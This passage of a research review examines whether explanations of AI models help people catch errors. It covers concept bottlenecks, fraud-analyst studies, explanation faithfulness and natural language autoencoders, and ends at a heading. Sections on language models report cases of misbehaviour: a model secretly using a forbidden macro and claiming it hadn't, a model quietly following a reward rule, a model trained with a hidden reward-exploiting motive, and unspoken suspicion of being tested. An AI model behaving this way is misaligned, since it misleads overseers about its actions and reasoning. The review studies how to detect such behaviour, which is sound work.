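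Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were never right on a case that the AI got wrong. Among doctors with written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential people by 19 percentage points, more than with any other display. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But each combination of display and order had about 19 doctors, so 19 points is around four people. The measure also doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right one time in nine would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing every case the AI got wrong, and so being counted as deferential.

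## Do named concepts and readable curves help people catch errors?

Most of the explanations those doctors saw came from models they could not read. Rudin would expect people to do better with a readable model, because they can look inside it for the part that causes a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its answers. But in three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected its serious mistakes less than people who could not.

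### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. For each apartment, they saw eight facts, including floor area and distance from the subway, and a price from a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed dollar amount and adds up the results. One version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used all eight facts. Some participants saw the dollar amounts, while others saw only the final price. The researchers made the versions give the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how much of the model people saw.

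In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. A separate group worked without a model.

The researchers had invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million to the $1.5 million price it predicted. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model could have spotted the problem from that amount, but they still valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average. Across both versions, people who saw the workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003).

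Seeing the two-fact model helped people guess its prices much more accurately, with an average error as much as $129,000 smaller than in other groups. People who saw all eight dollar amounts guessed worst, so a fully visible model can still be hard to understand. On ordinary apartments, people relied on the visible two-fact model no more than on the hidden eight-fact one. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

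A second experiment with 750 people used prices typical of the whole United States and had much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model and could then revise their estimates. This time, seeing the model's workings did not make people worse at correcting the inflated price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations. People who could see the two-fact model's workings guessed its price more accurately, so they may have started from a guess that was already too high. Or the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, and the disadvantage came back, which suggests that distraction was at least part of the problem. The disadvantage disappeared again when people saw a one-sentence warning in red that the apartment had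 an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning also helped people correct the price more in general, so it was more useful than showing them the model's workings.

In the three experiments where seeing the model's workings did harm, the reported statistics imply a small effect, about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Participants received a flat payment, so they earned nothing extra for being careful, and few can have known what a tiny apartment with three bathrooms is worth. A property valuer might have noticed the bathrooms without any warning. Still, the experiments show that people can miss a fault even when it is in plain view.

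### Sparrows and suspicious emails

A dollar amount per bathroom describes how a model works in general. A concept bottleneck model also shows what it detected in the case at hand, so people can compare that with what they see. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether this helps, with 705 lay participants in two studies.

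In the first study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model based its answer on six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, and the concepts were visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw the six concepts as boxes, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. A fourth group could also click on a box to switch its concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

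People classified 76% of the emails correctly on their own, 81% with the model's label and 83% with its concepts, whether or not they could edit the concepts. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). People may be less likely to trust a "legitimate" label if they can see that the model failed to detect an obvious threat or deadline.

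This result needs confirmation, because people who saw the same boxes and could also edit them did not do significantly better than people who saw only the label. People with no AI also did about as well on these emails as people who saw the concepts. The concepts may have kept wrong labels from misleading people, but there is no sign that they helped people notice anything they would otherwise have missed.

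The results for birds were different:

| Shown with the photograph | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures were calculated from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by about four points. Overall, only the two groups shown concepts did significantly better than people with no AI help, but they did not do significantly better than people shown just the label. Nearly all of the improvement came from birds that the model had classified correctly. On the birds it got wrong, people shown the concepts did no better than people shown just the label, and people with no AI help seem to have done best, although those differences were not significant.

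Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective and easy to recognise as possible, which makes sense if people have to check them. This advice fits their overall accuracy figures better than their results on catching the model's errors. The only clear improvement in catching errors came with the emails, where the concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 74% of the judgements for emails, compared with 90% for birds.

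Participants could in principle have caught far more of the misclassified birds. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the recorded ones, the model classified all 59 test photographs correctly. This test is easy because the dataset records the same features for every bird of a species. But for the photographs in the study, the researchers had checked that all six features were visible and recorded correctly. A participant who checked every box against the photograph and fixed the wrong ones should therefore nearly always have reached the right species.

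### The people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The others mostly used the boxes as intended. Participants who could edit, including those who never did, changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

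When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, the editable group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). The paper's conclusion that active interaction improves performance depends partly on this comparison, which has a serious self-selection problem.

Suppose a third of the people in every group are careless and get 70% right, while everyone else gets 85% right. Each group then averages 80%. If the careless people in the editable group never touch the boxes, leaving out the non-editors raises that group's average to 85%. The label-only group had no boxes to edit, so nobody is left out and its average stays at 80%. Editing appears to improve accuracy by five points, even though it had no effect in this example.

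Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference with emails. That is reasonable, but care may help more in comparing photographs than in judging the tone of an email. Stronger evidence is that, even among people who edited at least once, accuracy was higher on the birds for which they changed a concept. Differences between careful and careless people can't explain this, but participants chose which birds to edit. They may have edited mainly when they could see the feature clearly, and so would have got those birds right anyway.

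The safest comparison includes everyone who had the option to edit. In that comparison, editable concepts were four points better than the label alone for birds and two points better for emails, but neither difference was significant. A stronger test would pick people at random and require them to confirm or change every box before answering.

The bird study had another kind of uneven selection. The researchers excluded 209 of their 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study probably underestimates how much the AI helped overall.

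A wrong concept can also do harm when the label is right. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could see but not edit the concepts seemed less willing to accept a correct label when more of the concept boxes were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such trend. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and neither group's trend was significant alone. But the pattern resembles the confusing cases that Kayser and colleagues described, in which a poor explanation led clinicians to reject good advice.

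### Dermatologists with sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested editable concepts with twelve dermatology clinicians, including consultants and trainees. Each clinician looked at ten photographs of skin and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored 22 visible signs, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used the scores to suggest a diagnosis. Its diagnosis was right for 70% of these photographs. All the clinicians could move a slider to change the score for any sign and see whether the diagnosis changed, and half also had saliency maps.

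Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes on about 32 of the 120 photographs. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time where they changed something, and 81.8% of the time where nobody changed anything. Because 65.6% is close to the model's real accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that using the sliders brought clinicians' trust into line with that accuracy. But a clinician can agree with a model on 70% of cases and still accept many of its wrong diagnoses. The clinicians who used the sliders and those who didn't were about equally accurate, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

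Lower agreement also doesn't show that the sliders changed anyone's mind. A dermatologist who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to check the signs and correct them. Her doubt would then explain both the editing and the disagreement, and she might have rejected the diagnosis even without a slider.

The study could not separate these possibilities because it did not randomly assign some clinicians to see the signs without being able to change them. It also had no group that saw only the diagnosis, which would have shown whether the signs themselves made a difference, and no group that worked without AI. The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time overall, better than the model, but they might have done equally well alone. The published margins of error for the agreement figures treat all 120 decisions as independent, even though 12 people made them, so the figures look more certain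 than they are.

Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits to the signs changed the model's diagnosis. The edits made the signs more accurate but mostly didn't improve the diagnoses.

This is partly because clinicians made many of the changes to see what would happen, not to correct the model. The researchers counted 45 such explorations, in which a clinician moved a slider part of the way or changed the same sign more than once. Only 44 changes switched a sign between present and absent.

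A clinician's correction can be right but too small to change the diagnosis. Suppose that, in a simple additive model, the signs in a photograph add up to 2.0 points in favour of melanoma. If she removes a sign worth 0.4 points, 1.6 points remain and the diagnosis stays the same. She may consider that sign decisive, but the slider lets her change only whether it is present, not how much it counts. The sign she relies on most may also be missing from the list, because the researchers started with 48 clinical signs and kept only the 22 that appeared in at least 50 images.

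Corrections did improve the model's answers in the 2020 tests by Koh and colleagues. But in those tests software could correct every wrong concept, whereas these clinicians typically changed two or three signs per photograph. The robot experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues show that a single correction can be enough when the concepts are complete and well labelled. The dermatology model evidently didn't respond as well to the corrections clinicians wanted to make.

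Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. With an accurate model, people who saw these concepts made the best available move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Letting people edit the concepts brought no significant improvement, but with only 13 people in each group, an improvement could easily have gone undetected. Bogani and colleagues also point out that the sliders for editing concepts allowed intermediate values for facts that can only be true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, which may have confused players.

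### Finding the faulty part of a curve

Concepts help people examine one case at a time. The curves of an explainable boosting machine should be better for finding systematic faults, because each curve covers every value an input can take. Caruana's team could see from such curves that their pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, but they already knew about the problem.

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people could find such faults for themselves. In their pilot, 42 professionals from fields such as marketing, operations and healthcare predicted bicycle rentals with a deliberately weakened model. The researchers defined its faults as the ranges where it differed most from a second model trained on all the data. After practising, participants answered eight questions by picking the faulty range from six options. They chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for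 guessing. Their own predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. Having a chatbot instead of fixed written guidance made no difference.

The conditions were unusually favourable for catching errors. The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect, chose half of the 16 practice cases because the model was badly wrong on them, and gave immediate feedback during practice. But a doctor who uses a risk model may not find out for months whether a prediction was right, and she usually has no reason to expect half of the predictions to be far off.

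The feedback also makes it hard to tell how much the curves helped. Someone who learns that the model's prediction was much too high on a windy day can work out, without looking at a curve, that the model handles wind badly. Every participant had the curves, so the study had no comparison group without them. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group with an opaque model. They also want to use a more realistic share of errors, since seeing so many may have made people unusually suspicious.

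Even with a warning, feedback and access to the curves, people missed about two thirds of the faults. Similarly, data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study noticed fewer than half of the problems planted in census data. Participants in both studies did find some real faults, so the curves may still be useful to a team with several people and time to investigate.

### Fraud analysts at their own work

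The bicycle study recruited professionals for a task outside their profession. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real purchases from a large online shop. The experiment tested named features without a readable model. The shop's risk scores came from a random forest, and post-hoc methods picked out the six features with the most influence on each score. Green marked the features that made a purchase look genuine, and red marked those that made it look fraudulent.

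The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions, and about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in their normal work. The software had already approved the safest purchases and declined the riskiest, so the analysts saw mostly uncertain ones.

Counting right and wrong decisions would treat a $10 order like a $1,000 one. The researchers therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. With the costs they assumed, this works out as:

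$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of genuine orders declined} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all genuine orders}}$$

Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. Declining a genuine $100 order counts as an $80 loss, because some customers pay another way and others never return. A genuine order is worth four times its price because satisfied customers buy again.

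| Shown with the purchase | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Decisions correct | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP features | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter features | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME features | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
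| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster and more often correct, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts down, SHAP by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (all times include ten extra minutes for each purchase that an analyst passed on). The analysts still felt better informed, and the share of decisions they were sure about rose by more than ten percentage points.

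Most worryingly, the analysts caught about half of the frauds with the score alone but about 40% with any of the three real explanations (last column). Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the ten-point drop could be due to chance. The order of the conditions could also have contributed, since all three analysts saw the purchases first without a score, then with one, and finally with explanations, and may have become tired or less cautious along the way.

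The random and irrelevant explanations showed whether the content of an explanation mattered. Some pointed to details such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts gave these explanations much lower ratings for the quality of information, but lost about as much revenue with them as with the real ones, so the content of the real explanations didn't help them decide.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, published by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues in 2021, found that explanations improved accuracy. In that experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts could not pass any on, and every mistake counted equally. The benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions and more than doubled the number of purchases reviewed with the score alone. Their experiment can't show which change was responsible, but it suggests caution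 about results from studies in which half of the cases are wrong, including several experiments on written explanations.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the software to use the explanations to display the relevant details of a purchase prominently, which might have sped up their work instead of slowing it down.

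*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a second project by some of the same researchers, which supports this request. The task was modelled on how conference organisers match submitted papers with reviewers. Participants, who were not organisers, chose between documents with the help of a matching model. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident, and most found the highlights helpful, but they chose significantly worse than with the model's scores alone. In one example, the highlights missed a line about rising river levels, the only detail that set the right document apart. People chose better than with the scores alone when the researchers instead highlighted passages that the two documents had in common, regardless of what had influenced the model. Like the warning about the bathrooms, these highlights directed people's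 attention to the case itself.

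## Does the text describe what the model computed?

Highlights that didn't depend on the model helped people match documents, but they could not have exposed a fault in the model. Exposing a fault requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model computed. An explanation can be true and convincing without being faithful.

One of the biased models that Jabbour and colleagues built predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Suppose an 85-year-old's X-ray shows an opacity at the base of the right lung, and software that explains the model's predictions writes a sentence giving the opacity as the reason. The sentence describes the X-ray correctly, and it is plausible because radiologists diagnose pneumonia from such opacities. But it misdescribes the model, which would have predicted pneumonia even if her lungs were clear. "The patient is over 80" would be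 faithful to the model, but few doctors would find it convincing.

An explanation can accurately describe what a model computed and still be wrong about the patient. For example, if a model mistook the edge of a rib for an opacity, a sentence saying it had detected an opacity would be true to the model's computation, even though the X-ray shows only a rib there.

### What connects the words to the computation

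A clinician can look for the opacity herself, but she can't see whether the model used it. To judge that, she has to rely on the connection between the text and the model's computation, which differs between forms of textual access.

| Form of text | What connects it to the computation | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a query run on the model | Software runs the model and reports the result | The software may have run the wrong query |
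| Concept that the answer passes through | The model computes its answer from the concept's score | The score may carry information that the name leaves out |
| Reason generated alongside the answer | Usually only training on similar text | The same answer could have come with a different reason |
| Description of activations | A second model reads the first model's internal numbers | The second model may guess, or describe only the input |

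The queries that TalkToModel executes are the most closely connected to what the model computed, at least for questions about what the model predicts. Written reasons have the weakest connection. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of its input and can affect the answer, but so can factors that the reasoning leaves out.

### When a score contains more than its name

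A concept bottleneck model's answer depends on its concept scores, but this does not guarantee that the text closely matches what the model computed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept but does not prevent it from also containing other information, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a knee model scores bone spurs at 0.80 for one knee and 0.95 for another. Both knees have spurs, so the label is right both times. But if the model has learned to raise this score when the joint space is also narrow, it can use the difference to give the second knee a worse grade. A radiologist will then credit the spurs with an effect that came from the narrowing. If she sets both scores to 1, she correctly records that both knees have spurs but erases the information about narrowing, which could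 make the grades less accurate. Corrections backfired this way in the robot experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues when software had labelled the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

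Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it, $C_j$ is another concept and $Y$ is the right answer. In the first form, the model's score for bone spurs carries more information about joint narrowing than the actual presence of spurs does. In the second, it carries more information about the arthritis grade. One warning sign of leakage is accuracy that is too high. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts alone.

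Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches it some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to stay accurate when someone supplies all the true concept values, so that corrections still work. This helps experts correct the model more than it helps them understand it. An expert looking for a systematic fault still can't tell what the leaked information is, and it could be the presence of a ruler in the photograph.

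### The reasons language models give

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a language model's answer, but they can change part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused the error. An explanation that blamed an arithmetic slip would have been plausible but wrong.

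Karvonen and colleagues ran the same procedure on models that write out their reasoning. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from that reasoning, and some cases of unfaithful reasoning. These cases show that unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use, but not how common it is, because the procedure looks for surprising behaviour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples, both from tests at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use a macro, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but a scoring rule in its instructions rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an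 even number and never mentioned the rule. The second result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

A model might explain itself better if it could observe its own internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of evidence that models can do this. In the first, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did just as well, so the models may have been predicting the labels from the input too. In the second, models had detected when researchers tampered with their activations. Four openly available models often reported tampering when Singh and colleagues had changed only the prompt. Models may therefore explain themselves much as an outside observer would, by making an informed guess from the text.

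Training can improve those guesses. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their answer, and the models' predictions improved even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a doctor would read, gave mixed results.

### From activation to text and back

A model's activations might contain information that is missing from its stated reasons. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. Each autoencoder uses three copies of the same language model. The first copy is the target, whose activations the researchers want to understand, and it does not change during training.

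The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The second copy, the activation verbaliser, receives this list of numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is the share of variance explained:

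$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where a reconstructor that always gave the average activation would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

A description can score well without being readable or true. Early versions sometimes produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The verbaliser thus first learns to imitate guesses Claude made from the text alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

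The descriptions an autoencoder starts from strongly affect how plausible its explanations are after training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, their autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard one, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Training on reconstruction evidently did little to remove implausible claims.

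Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, say we should expect this because a description only has to contain enough information to pick out the right activation, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them.

### What the descriptions got right

Some evidence links the descriptions to what the model does. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

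They also ran five tests with known answers, such as whether the descriptions revealed a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show that the descriptions contain the information but not that anyone needs the descriptions to get it.

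A stronger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor that could read the descriptions discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data used to create it. With other tools, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found, and descriptions from a later layer of the network didn't mention the scoring system.

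The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised tests more often than its output mentioned. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations had a description indicating that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and in seven of those ten its output never mentioned the suspicion. These descriptions became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief. An activation that only registered artificial wording would also respond to more realistic prompts.

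### A convenient interface with false statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call natural language autoencoders "a convenient and expressive interface for interpretability". With sparse autoencoders, the older method that Bouzid and colleagues used on MAIRA-2, a person or a language model has to work out what each feature means from the inputs that activate it. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions in English, so this step isn't needed, and software can search or summarise thousands of descriptions at once. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar case for their activation oracles in 2025. None of the tests of natural language autoencoders measured whether the descriptions helped people understand a model better or faster. The writing in the descriptions also got worse during training, and describing every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens takes too much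 computation to be practical.

The larger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the descriptions contain many false statements. One was that the rhyme prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to tell which statements were true.

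All these checks compare a description with the model's input text, so anyone who has that text can catch the errors. The main reason to use the tool is its statements about what the model was planning or suspecting, but there is no text to check those against.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Their method can reward only statements that someone can verify, so it may not make statements about the model's reasoning more accurate.

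Activation oracles, which learn from questions with known answers, make false statements too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question could raise or lower scores by as much as ten percentage points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason about making brand names memorable. The researchers found such errors harder to interpret than an autoencoder's, because an oracle can use the question to construct a plausible answer. An oracle's failure to mention a concept can also mislead, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

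### Could the words come from the input alone?

A reader can also learn nothing about the model from a true description. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier verbalisers, LIT and Patchscopes. They call information privileged if it is available only from inside the model. They first released the study in September 2025, before natural language autoencoders existed.

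Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work. The target model reads about a subject such as the United States, and the verbaliser has to name a related fact, such as the currency, from the activations. They gave an ordinary copy of the language model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. With Llama 3, this copy was right 64% of the time, the same as LIT and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. With a second model, Ministral, it did better than both.

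Next they trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. This roughly matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the target's input and answering from its own general knowledge.

To separate what the two models knew, the researchers invented people and taught facts about them only to the target model. When the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue, LIT was right 3% of the time. With invented names and invented facts, both verbalisers scored zero on every question.

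This is strong evidence that these verbalisers relied on their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they failed to use information available in the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have contained much of the information in an accessible form.

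Newer verbalisers can report information that isn't in the text, at least when it is a secret that researchers have trained into a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on models trained to play Taboo with a secret word. The verbalisers had been trained before the word was added to the models, and their descriptions named it at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word from most such models by describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions named the word most often at the start of a reply, before the model had written that reply's hint, which could have given the word away.

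Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can bring out information missing from a model's direct answers. The small model Qwen3-8B guessed a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. The information was therefore already in the text, and the descriptions compensated for Qwen3-8B's limited ability to infer it from the text.

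The auditing test with the hidden motive is harder to interpret because the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same information in its own weights. It sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the supposed flaws, and this detail could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. The source may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model learned, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what led to a particular answer.

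### Telling a true account from a close rival

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a reader reject an account that is nearly right. The study first proves that a reconstruction score can't show whether they do. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "copyright" and "trademark" in its descriptions, and its reconstructor swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead every human reader.

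The experiment used conversations with two open models, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote short accounts that were true of the conversation, and then up to eight rivals to each account with one or two details changed. A different language model read the autoencoder's description and picked the account that it supported. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with guessing at 0.5. Some rivals looked wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from an unrelated conversation and used that score as a floor:

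$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

For Qwen, the descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 26%. A judge who read Qwen's conversation transcripts instead of the descriptions gained almost 100%, partly because the researcher had kept only alternatives that a judge could reject by reading the transcript. The descriptions did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. They roughly identified which conversation the model was having but did not reliably show what was in it.

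A transcript is a better source for such facts anyway, so a second experiment tested for something a transcript doesn't contain, namely whether a hint caused the model's answer. In one example, Qwen answered B to a multiple-choice question when given no hint. It switched to D when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, so that hint caused the answer. A hint that the professor favoured B made no difference, since Qwen had already chosen B without it. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted answer, so the two cases can be distinguished only by checking the run without a hint.

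None of Qwen's 465 descriptions or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering, which is accurate for a model taking a test but leaves out why it chose D. Qwen's descriptions didn't help the language model judge on this question. Yet a simple classifier reading the activations could partly separate the two cases, scoring about 0.73 for Qwen and up to 0.87 for Gemma, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. The experiment covers only one autoencoder for each of two fairly small models. It also reads them at a single position, so a description from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

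Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with more natural behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A person who is worse than Opus 4.8 at guessing from the conversation might gain more from these tools, but the study didn't test this.

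### Who has used these tools

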